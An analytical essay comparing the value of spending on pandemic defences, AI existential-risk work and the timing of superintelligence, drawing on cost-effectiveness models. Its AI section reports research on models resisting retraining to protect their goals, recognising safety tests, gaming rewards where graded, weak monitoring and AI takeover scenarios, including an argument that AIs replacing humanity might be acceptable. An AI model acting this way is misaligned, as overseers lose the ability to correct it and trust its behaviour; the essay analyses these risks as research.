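Manufacturing does not explain the wait, because the Serum Institute of India has already made about 620,000 doses. The time between the first volunteer and the efficacy trial was 129 days, almost the same as Moderna's 133. Preparing a vaccine technology in advance therefore helped with design and production but did not shorten the early trials. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) puts confirmed deaths at about 3,500 in mid-September. By the end of November, they had risen to nearly 6,000.

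Researchers and regulators could also prepare for this stage before an outbreak by agreeing on a trial design, contracts with hospitals and the minimum evidence a vaccine needs to enter an efficacy trial. Some delay would remain, because volunteers take weeks to develop an immune response and doctors must watch for side effects.

Funding for vaccine preparedness is small compared with the cost of an emergency response. In September, Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged $240 million to CEPI's 2027–2031 strategy (CEPI, 2026), less than 2% of what Operation Warp Speed had committed by the end of 2020. CEPI is also spending up to $8.9 million on an RNA vaccine technology that does not need freezers (CEPI, *India ramps up Disease X preparedness with $8.9 million funding boost*, 2026). Newsroom America's *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026) reports that Britain supports a World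 Bank plan to release money for vaccines at the first warning signs, and that countries are still negotiating a system for sharing pathogen samples and the benefits of research on them.

### Defences for a worse pandemic

Even a vaccine developed in 100 days could come too late for a much deadlier virus, which might kill or frighten away the people who make vaccines, deliver food and run power stations. Some viruses also resist vaccination. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives the example of HIV, for which scientists have failed to develop a vaccine in 40 years. Defences that work against any virus from the first day may therefore do more than vaccines to prevent extinction.

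Intercept, a $500 million philanthropic fund launched in 2026, supports a shot, spray or pill that protects healthy people against many respiratory viruses at once, and equipment that removes viruses from indoor air. Its funders include Stripe, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections* explains why drugs and air cleaning work best together. If each infected person would infect three others in an unprotected population, an outbreak shrinks only when protection prevents more than two thirds of those infections. A drug that is 90% effective and reaches 60% of people prevents 54%, so each case still leads to about 1.4 more. If air cleaning also removes 75% of the virus from half of the places where people infect each other, each case leads to fewer than 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. If the drug is only 75% effective, Intercept's minimum goal, each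 case leads to about 1.03 others even with the air cleaning, and the outbreak grows very slowly. This arithmetic assumes that the drug stops people from spreading the virus as well as from becoming ill, and spread at home would make outbreaks harder to stop.

Far-UVC is one of the most promising ways to clean air. It is ultraviolet light at wavelengths that inactivate microbes but barely penetrate human skin and eyes. In a room-sized chamber, it reduced airborne bacteria by 98.4%, as much as replacing the air 184 times an hour would (Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*). By comparison, American health authorities recommend at least five air changes an hour in workplaces.

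Evidence that far-UVC prevents infections is much weaker. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared ten Danish care homes without lamps to one with lamps in its common rooms and one with lamps in its bedrooms too. After adjustment for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer hospital-treated infections than the homes without lamps. The home that also had bedroom lamps had only 31% fewer, a difference that could be chance and would be odd if the lamps were preventing the infections. The researchers did not assign homes at random, one of them works for the lamp maker, and they call the results preliminary.

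Randomised trials of older technologies are discouraging. Conventional ultraviolet lamps in the common areas of Australian care homes made little difference, with 3.81 respiratory infections per zone in six weeks with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off (ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025)). A British trial in 95 care homes found no evidence that air filters reduced winter infections, according to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*. Covering most of the places people share might still help, since lamps in common areas cannot stop infections in bedrooms, but these results are a good reason to test far-UVC properly before installing it everywhere. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* describes a randomised trial comparing far-UVC with identical-looking placebo lamps over three years.

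Protective equipment has the advantage that we already know how it works. A well-fitting respirator filters out airborne particles even if nobody has identified the virus. Reusable models with replaceable filters can last for months, so governments could stockpile them for essential workers.

### Which defences need approval reform

Drug-approval reform would help with only some of these defences. The table describes the position in the United States.

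| Defence | Does it need medical approval? | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine against a new virus | Yes, usually for emergency use | Trial plans and evidence standards agreed in advance, and spare factory capacity |
| Broad antiviral for healthy people | Yes, after very large safety trials | Cheaper trials, and a way for makers to earn money from prevention |
| Far-UVC lamps and air filters | No, for ordinary offices and schools | Real-world trials, product standards and building rules |
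| Respirators for workers | No clinical trials, but they need certification | Stockpiles and factories that can expand |

The lack of a regulator like the FDA may even hold back far-UVC. Anyone can buy a lamp, but no agency tells schools or employers whether it is safe and effective. Works in Progress adds that no manufacturer wants to pay for an expensive trial whose results would help its competitors just as much. Philanthropists or governments could fund the trials instead.

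### What general medical research contributes

Research on other diseases supplies some of the tools for pandemic defence. Intercept hopes to adapt immune-boosting compounds that researchers are testing in cancer treatment. In an appendix to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy adds that new technologies usually start out expensive and become cheaper. Governments can therefore use a discovery for defence before small groups can afford to use it for attack. If so, even general science might favour defence, provided governments pay for defences quickly.

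Medical advances often don't protect against pandemics. A better heart drug, for example, does almost nothing to stop a new virus. Even relevant research can go unfunded. Vaccine technology was ready before the 2026 Ebola outbreak, but nobody had paid to turn it into a Bundibugyo vaccine. Work on broad antivirals grew rapidly in 2020, then stalled for lack of money once Covid-19 vaccines became available. *Leveraging Insight from Centuries of Outbreak Preparedness to Improve Modern Planning Efforts* (2020) finds that advances such as better nutrition make people more resilient to disease in general, but that few medical advances protect against the whole range of pandemic threats.

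Some research meant to prevent pandemics could also make them more likely. Scientists who study which viruses might become dangerous can publish findings that help an attacker, and accidents can happen in their laboratories. The same knowledge may also help attackers sooner than vaccine developers, who have to test their products for safety. These risks apply to some kinds of virus research, but hardly at all to air filters, respirators or trial networks. Funders can therefore avoid much of the danger by choosing projects whose results would be of little use to an attacker.

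### How much of medicine this supports

Saving lives in a pandemic like Covid-19 is worth little in the long-run calculation. If each of the 8.3 million people in Barnsley and colleagues' estimate had gained 15 years, the total would equal about six days of present world welfare. In the million-year example, cutting existential risk by one in 640 million would be worth as much. The longtermist case for pandemic defence therefore depends mainly on preventing extinction, and most medical research does not affect the risk of extinction.

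Suppose a programme has a one-in-ten chance of producing defences a year sooner, and these defences remove a tenth of the extinction risk from engineered viruses. Its expected value is about 58 days of present world welfare on the superforecasters' figures and 23 years on the experts', compared roughly with 10 days for the approval campaign in the previous section. The programme's gains are equivalent to cutting existential risk by about one in 60 million and one in 430,000 respectively. The gains would be smaller if the defences arrived before the danger began, or if attackers could design a virus to get around them.

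## Spending to reduce existential risk from AI

How much good a dollar of AI risk work does depends on four quantities:

Value per dollar = chance of an AI catastrophe × share of that chance the work removes × value of the future ÷ cost

The chance, the share and the cost are empirical estimates. The value of the future also depends on a moral view.

### What a billion dollars might achieve

Greaves and MacAskill make this calculation with deliberately cautious figures. Experts at the time tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1% to 10%, but Greaves and MacAskill assume only 0.1% over the coming century. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. The spending would therefore lower existential risk by at least 1% of 0.1%, or one in 100,000.

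If the future holds 10¹⁴ people, the reduction in existential risk from spending $1 billion on AI risk work is worth as much as saving a billion lives, or 100 lives for every $100. Bednets save 0.025 lives for the same $100, so AI risk work does 4,000 times as much good per dollar. In the million-year example, the $1 billion is worth 100 years of present world welfare. At that rate, $90 million would do as much good as bringing all progress forward by a year, and about $270,000 would match the ten days of present world welfare expected from a campaign for faster drug approval.

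Greaves and MacAskill make a similar estimate for pandemics. They put the chance that a pandemic causes extinction within 100 years at about one in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower that chance by 1%. With 10¹⁴ future people, each $100 then saves 0.02 lives, about 5,000 times fewer than AI risk work. But the pandemic estimate is for spending on health systems in general, which were not designed to prevent extinction. Its costs come from World Bank figures, whereas the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes is Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement.

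AI risk work could still do more good than bednets even if that judgement is far too optimistic. With 10¹⁴ future people, the two would do equal good if $1 billion spent on AI risk prevented only one catastrophe in 400,000.

### How likely a catastrophe is

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects estimates of the risk ranging from below 0.01%, given by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone. Superforecasters put the risk at 0.38%. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast implies about a 3% chance that AI causes extinction or something close to it by 2100. Ord estimates existential risk from AI at about 10%. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers found a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

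The table shows what $1 billion achieves at several of these levels of risk, assuming that it prevents 1% of catastrophes and that every catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Who gives this figure | Cost per present life saved | Value in the million-year example, in years of present world welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | LeCun | Over $125,000 | Under 10 |
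| 0.1% | Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumption | $12,500 | 100 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters | $3,300 | 380 |
| 3% | Metaculus forecasters | $420 | 3,000 |
| 5% | AI researchers, lower median | $250 | 5,000 |
| 10% | Ord | $125 | 10,000 |

Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so even a donor who cares only about people alive today should prefer AI risk work if the risk of an AI catastrophe is above roughly 0.3%. If $1 billion prevented only 0.1% of catastrophes, the risk would have to be above 3%. The value in the million-year example, by contrast, depends on an impersonal view, because nearly all of that value comes from the lives of people not yet born.

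Growiec and Prettner divide the risk into steps. AI that does every economically valuable task better than people must first arrive, and then take over the most important decisions. Catastrophe can then happen either because the AI's goals conflict with human welfare from the start, or because they begin well and go wrong later, when nobody can correct them. If every step has even odds, the first path has a probability of 12.5% and the second 6.25%, about 19% in total. Growiec and Prettner chose these odds as an illustration and know of no expert who has estimated each step separately. People can reach the same total with very different beliefs about the steps, so two people who both say 20% may disagree about which work would help.

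Conflict between an AI's goals and human welfare might not lead to extinction. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) argues that a superintelligence with no concern for people could still have reasons to spare them. If several such systems competed, people could move away from the greediest one. A single patient system might take part of what people produce each year, because killing them would end the supply. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires that people can't punish or escape the AI and that it cares little about the future.

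This gives people alive now a better chance of survival, but it does much less to protect humanity's long-run potential. Permanent life under a superintelligence that taxes its subjects could be an existential catastrophe. The argument also depends on human work being worth keeping, which is doubtful if machines can do it more cheaply.

### How much people would pay to protect themselves

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much people would spend on their own safety, ignoring later generations. American government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a roughly 0.3% risk of death from Covid-19.

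His model has a single extinction risk that arrives after ten years. In the main version, the risk starts at 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable half. People choose how to divide GDP between consumption and safety, and the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years. This lowers the risk to 0.67%.

The best level of spending depends on the size of the risk, the effectiveness of the work and the value people place on the rest of their lives. Halving the initial risk lowers it to 8.3% of GDP, and it would be 5.9% if spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk. Also counting one future generation, the same size as the present one, raises the best level to 29.5%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in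 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was small or the work achieved little. People would also spend nothing at Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% risk, with the other main assumptions unchanged.

But the model appears to understate the cost of this spending. Ten years at 15.8% of GDP would cost each American about $134,000 and lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. This seems to be because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. If we count the full cost and keep his other assumptions, no spending is worthwhile unless the risk is above about 2.4%. The AI researchers' median of 5% would still justify some spending, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not.

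Jones is also much more pessimistic than Greaves and MacAskill about how much risk spending can remove. With American GDP at about $30 trillion, $1 billion removes roughly 0.001% of the risk in the main version of his model, while Greaves and MacAskill assume it removes 1%, more than 800 times as much. This difference largely explains why AI risk work looks cheap for people alive now in the table, while Jones's model can recommend spending nothing.

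### How much a planner would pay for certainty

Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk from AI. Suppose an AI that has taken control has a 1% chance of killing everyone immediately. If it doesn't, there is a 1% chance that its goals go wrong and it kills everyone 50 years later. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption each year. If AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year and the planner discounts later welfare by 3% a year, the planner would give up about 25%.

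The results depend on how fast AI makes the economy grow, how heavily the planner discounts the future, and how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The figures above assume that doubling people's consumption adds the same welfare however rich they are. If extra consumption loses value faster than that, as most estimates suggest, a life of immense wealth is only a little better than an ordinary good life. The planner would then give up nearly all consumption to avoid extinction, or would prefer not to build such AI.

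The estimates also depend on the value placed on a year of life now. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that it is worth nearly 11 times a year's consumption, compared with 4.5 times in Jones's model. With Jones's value, the lowest figure in their table for these risks falls from 12% of consumption to about 6%.

This planner gives some weight to future generations, because the model has no end date. But at a discount rate of 3%, welfare a century from now counts for only about 5% of its full value, so the result requires much less concern for the future than longtermism does.

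Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. Their calculation supports this less firmly than they suggest, because the planner in their model pays to eliminate the risk with certainty, and the model doesn't include an estimate of how much risk a given amount of spending would remove. They also say that even LeCun's low estimate of the risk would justify giving up 10% of consumption. But the two 1% risks they use apply only if an AI takes control, and the chance of that is one in 200 in the scenario they match to LeCun. The overall risk is then about 0.01%, and the planner would give up far less than 10% of consumption to remove it.

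### What donors actually spend

Donors gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, based on totals calculated from the *AI safety funder bulletin*. These totals may count some grants twice, and they exclude AI companies' own spending. Donors associated with effective altruism spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

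Even $1.8 billion is tiny compared with Jones's recommendation. DT Next's *Future-proofing* puts 1% of American GDP at about $300 billion, more than 160 times as much. The estimate it gives for worldwide spending in 2024, just over $100 million, now looks too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year.

The rapid growth in funding still weakens the case for spending more. Suppose that each doubling of the field's annual budget removes the same share of the risk. The field spent around $50 million in 2020, so an extra $1 billion a year would have doubled its budget more than four times. Adding $1 billion to a budget of $1.8 billion achieves only about two thirds of a doubling, and so removes about a seventh as much risk. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 100 years of present world welfare would fall to about 15 years.

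Funding for AI safety may grow greatly. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. Only part would go to AI safety, but even a small part could multiply the field's budget.

### Does the work succeed?

Late-2026 evidence supports the need for AI risk work more strongly than it supports any estimate of that work's results. In October, three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a claim by Anthropic, a leading AI company, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such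 harm. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards.

The researchers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company left out of the public version. They based their review only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but requested only minor changes.

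If the risk from AI is low because models lack the ability to do harm, it should rise as they improve. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Outsiders can't easily check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed.

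These reviews strengthen the case that AI risk work is needed, but they do not show that past spending on alignment has made models safe. They do suggest practical projects. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise safety tests more often than the company believes. Researchers could look for tests that models can't recognise and improve the monitoring of AI systems in use.

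Some of that research will rely on AI. Growiec and Prettner describe the industry's main plan as using each generation of AI to help align the next. If an AI did poor safety research that looked good, money spent on this plan would buy less than it appeared to, so people would still need to check the results.

Models may also resist correction. Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI will tend to protect its present goals, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. They add that Greenblatt and colleagues observed this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Retraining may therefore not reliably correct a model with the wrong goals.

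Growiec and Prettner also raise researcher Ajeya Cotra's worry that models trained on human feedback will learn to earn a high reward by any means. Such a model may behave well only where it expects to be graded, so good test results would be less reassuring. Researchers could test whether changing the training reduces this tendency.

None of this evidence shows what share of catastrophes $1 billion would prevent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) estimates a related effect by modelling an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research to make AI more capable. The company initially gives 5% to safety research. If it moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, the modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Over 18 months,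 customers lose about two months' worth of services.

These reductions follow from Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge, so they are not evidence that the research works. If it does work, the model supports spending early, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage.

### If later centuries are just as dangerous

Preventing a catastrophe this century is worth less if another is likely soon afterwards. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad shows that if existential risk is high now and stays equally high in every later century, the future we save is correspondingly short. This is an objection to people who think the risk is high, who often treat that as a reason to spend more on reducing it.

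Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and humanity can then expect to last about five centuries, counting this one. Two per cent of five centuries is a tenth of a century. If the risk is instead 1% in every century, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points, but humanity can expect 100 centuries. The gain is again a tenth of a century. In general,

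Value of the work = share of this century's risk removed × value of one century

Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, however large the risk was. That would still be an enormous benefit, but far less than the value of a million years.

The values are astronomical again if we live in a time of perils, after which existential risk falls to a low level. The table assumes a risk of 20% a century during the dangerous period and 0.01% a century afterwards. It also assumes that life is ten times as good as now, as it is for most of the million-year example, and that $1 billion cuts existential risk this century by one in 100,000.

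| Dangerous centuries after this one | Centuries humanity can expect if it survives this one | Value of the $1 billion, in present world welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 years |
| 5 | about 3,300 | 33 years |
| 20 | about 120 | 1.2 years |
| 50 | about 5 | 19 days |

The time of perils must therefore be short, and the risk after it must be very low. Even if the time of perils ended this century, a later risk of 1% a century would limit the expected future to about 100 centuries.

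Thorstad examines several reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds none of them strong enough. People may become wiser, or they may settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. Growiec and Prettner also describe Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies choose to spend more on safety and eventually reduce the risk. Thorstad replies that the greatest dangers come from new technology, but Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as their source.

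AI may offer a better reason to expect a safer future. If the main danger comes from the first superintelligence, humanity faces it only once. A safe superintelligence could then reduce other risks by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament. But Growiec and Prettner point out that advanced AI could help people make deadly pathogens, and that its goals could go wrong long after it had started out safe. The time of perils would end only if the AI stayed safe and controlled other dangers.

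Thorstad's argument does not affect the value of AI risk work to people alive now. If the work saves present lives for $250 each, it does so whatever happens in later centuries. If the danger continues, an early cure also has less long-run value, but it is worth just as much to living patients. Someone who doubts that the danger will end has good reason to compare medicine and AI risk work mainly by what they do for people this century.

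### Acting on thin evidence

There are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate the chance of one, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands. A critic could reasonably argue that a donor learns very little from multiplying one guess by another and then by the enormous value of the future.

One reply is that the conclusion does not require precise figures. If there are 10¹⁴ future people, Greaves and MacAskill's estimates could be thousands of times too high and AI risk work would still do as much good as bednets. Some people give very small probabilities less weight than expected value does, which would reduce that margin.

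Greaves and MacAskill add that uncertainty is a reason to pay for better information. A donor could fund research into which projects lower the risk, or save the money until a better opportunity appears. Saving is less attractive if superintelligence may arrive soon, since the money could come too late.

Neither reply rules out the possibility that some AI risk work does harm. A large margin protects against an overestimate, but if a project raises the risk, a larger future makes the harm greater.

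### Could safety work speed up AI?

Safety work can do harm most obviously by speeding up AI. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so companies can earn more from it and build the next one sooner. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance AI's capabilities, and that outsiders can't easily tell which kind of research a company is doing.

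By a rough calculation, a $1 billion programme would have to bring AI forward by nearly seven months to cancel its own benefit. This assumes that each $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, the figure Greaves and MacAskill use, and that the whole field spends $1.8 billion a year. If AI arrives a month sooner, the field loses a month of work, which would have removed about 0.15% of the risk. A smaller speed-up would be enough to cancel the benefit if governments and the public were also using the time to prepare. Whether a later arrival is better overall depends on what else AI would bring, including cures.

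The risk that safety work will make AI more powerful depends on the type of work. Research that makes models more obedient has obvious commercial uses, so companies have their own reasons to pay for it. Independent tests for deception, better monitoring and agreements between companies or countries carry much less of this risk. Donors can favour these, and before funding other projects they can ask whether a company would pay for the work anyway.

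## Hurrying or delaying superintelligence for the sake of its cures

A safe superintelligence might cure most diseases and stop ageing. Delaying it to make it safer would delay those cures, and many people would die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people alive today should be willing to wait. He had put safety before speed in *Astronomical Waste*, but here he counts only existing people and finds that an early launch can be worth a high risk of killing everyone.

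### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will certainly die without one. Disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

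Suppose we must launch superintelligence now or never, and a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the risk would have to be below one third.

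The last two rows of the table apply assumptions from Bostrom's later models to the same choice. One is a 3% annual discount rate, and the other is that an extra year of life matters less to someone who already expects to live a long time.

| Life after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, as good as life now | 97% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good | 98.6% |
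| 60 years, as good as life now | 33% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 67% |
| 1,400 years, as good as life now, with a 3% discount | 44% |
| The same, with extra years also worth less in a long life | 35% |

The famous 97% therefore depends on people caring as much about the year 3000 as about next year.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom assumes that their work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best time to launch comes when another year of safety work would no longer make up for another year of deaths:

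Best wait = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work lowers it, and *ρ* is the discount rate. If the result is zero or negative, an immediate launch is best for people alive today. The table applies the formula to two starting risks.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk | From 20%, with a 3% discount | From 50%, with a 3% discount |
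|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 29 years |
| 5% | none | 8.8 years | none | 15 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 3.7 years | 7.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Without a discount, long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety work makes moderate progress. If progress is very slow, people die waiting for little extra safety, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

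A 3% discount lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of later centuries of life but leaves dying soon almost as bad as before. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, a discount can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. In the model, everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a world of eight billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the population. If the risk falls by 5% a year, people should launch once it is down to 32% at the model's death rate, but should wait until it is about 12% at the actual rate. For a wait of a decade or two, the right threshold lies in between, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow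 older.

The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a delay that a healthy 20-year-old could easily live through. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch. Treatments that extended life without superintelligence would favour a later launch, because fewer people would die waiting.

Wanting the cures soon is no reason to neglect AI risk work. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching it at the best time gives people another 774 years of life on average. If better safety research made the risk fall by 10% a year, the average would be 910 years.

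### Hurrying first and pausing later

Safety research may go much faster once researchers have the system they are trying to make safe. They could then test it under restrictions and use its abilities in their research, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing which methods will still work on stronger ones. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months after developers build such a system, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems.

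In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to build the system, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It can even be worth hurrying to build the system, because a year of safety work with the real system lowers the risk more than a year of work beforehand.

He does not recommend fixing the length of the pause in advance. In one version of the model, researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and riskier systems fail more often. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing.

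This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, for which there is little evidence. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. If the burst does not come, developers who hurried will have given up years of preparation for nothing.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading AI company to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads last only a few months. A government ban could last longer, but it might push the work into military or secret projects, or become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a ban, AI could also advance suddenly and dangerously when the ban ended.

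### The same choice when future people count

All these results rest on a person-affecting view. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had also planned an impersonal analysis, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

A simple example shows how much the moral view matters. Suppose launching superintelligence today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a year of safety work would lower this to 9.5%. During that year, 0.8% of people would die of other causes. For people alive today, launching now gives an average of 1,260 more years of life and waiting gives 1,258, so launching now is slightly better for them.

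On an impersonal view, waiting is better because it raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 90.5%. In the million-year example, that half a percentage point is worth 50,000 years of present world welfare. Even if the delay held back all progress by a year, the loss would be only about 9 years of present world welfare. Launching now would be better only if the future were worth less than about 1,800 such years.

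An impersonal view does not favour waiting forever, because other dangers could end humanity in the meantime. Suppose those dangers add up to an existential risk of 0.1% a year, and a safe superintelligence would remove them. If the launch risk keeps falling by 5% a year, the best wait is about 32 years, or about 77 years if the other dangers add up to only 0.01% a year.

### Objections to the gamble

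The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out most of what people want. Many people care whether humanity continues after they die. Bostrom discusses concern for children and grandchildren, which favours a later launch, but thinks concern for parents and grandparents roughly cancels it out. He does not count anyone's concern for people not yet born.

Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but his point about consent does not depend on the exact number. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence without asking anyone else. Häggström would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also complains that postponing the impersonal analysis lets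 Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that policymakers may draw from the paper.

The 97% threshold is harder to accept when the deaths are certain. Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula could also represent the expected share of the population that dies at launch. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and give everyone else another 1,400 years would be acceptable under the formula. Hardly anyone would agree to that. Yet a 96% chance of killing everyone is arguably worse, because a launch that kills 96% of people leaves survivors who could have descendants.

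Bostrom answers that the simple model shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not what level of risk is acceptable. It leaves out fairness, for example, and the paper does not claim to support any particular policy. There may also be a moral difference between killing some people to benefit others and allowing a technology that might kill everyone. This defence is reasonable, but if we accept it, raising life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch. The same difficulty arises at the lower risks in the timing model, where the recommended launch in one case carries a 32% chance of killing everyone.

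The formula also treats death as the worst possible result. People might instead survive under a cruel and permanent dictatorship, which would be a reason to accept less risk. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of building one.

### If AI took humanity's place

Some people who care about the far future still see no overwhelming reason for delay. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that an asteroid could permanently destroy intelligent life on Earth, whereas AIs that killed humanity might build their own civilisation and settle space. Barnett thinks their lives could have moral value. He therefore thinks the choice mainly concerns the eight billion people alive today, whom AI might kill or save.

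He would accept a one-year delay to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to lower it by one. Counting lives supports both judgements. Ten percentage points is equivalent to 800 million deaths, far more than the 62 million people who die of all causes in a year. One percentage point is equivalent to 80 million, far fewer than the 620 million who die in ten years. If AI could prevent all those deaths, a delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points a year to save more lives than would be lost by waiting.

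Barnett favours speed because he thinks extinction is very unlikely and that delay would do little to prevent it. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. But this supports deploying AI gradually, since people need time to find and fix each fault. The argument also depends on people surviving the first serious failure.

He adds that current models nearly always behave well and that he sees no evidence that they are only pretending. But this is weak evidence that much stronger systems will behave well, and METR's reviewers attribute the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to the models' limited abilities.

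Replying to Barnett's post, Denkenberger argued that a future run by AIs is very unlikely to be exactly as good as one run by people, and that with so much at stake, even a small difference matters enormously. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the loss of human control, in which case most of the future would be the same either way.

That possibility greatly lowers the stakes, but they can still be very large. Suppose a future run by AIs would be 90% as good as one run by people, and preventing a takeover now has only a 1% chance of keeping people in control for good. In the million-year example, preventing the takeover is still worth 10,000 years of present world welfare. For someone who thinks AIs would use the future better than people would, the same calculation favours letting them take over.

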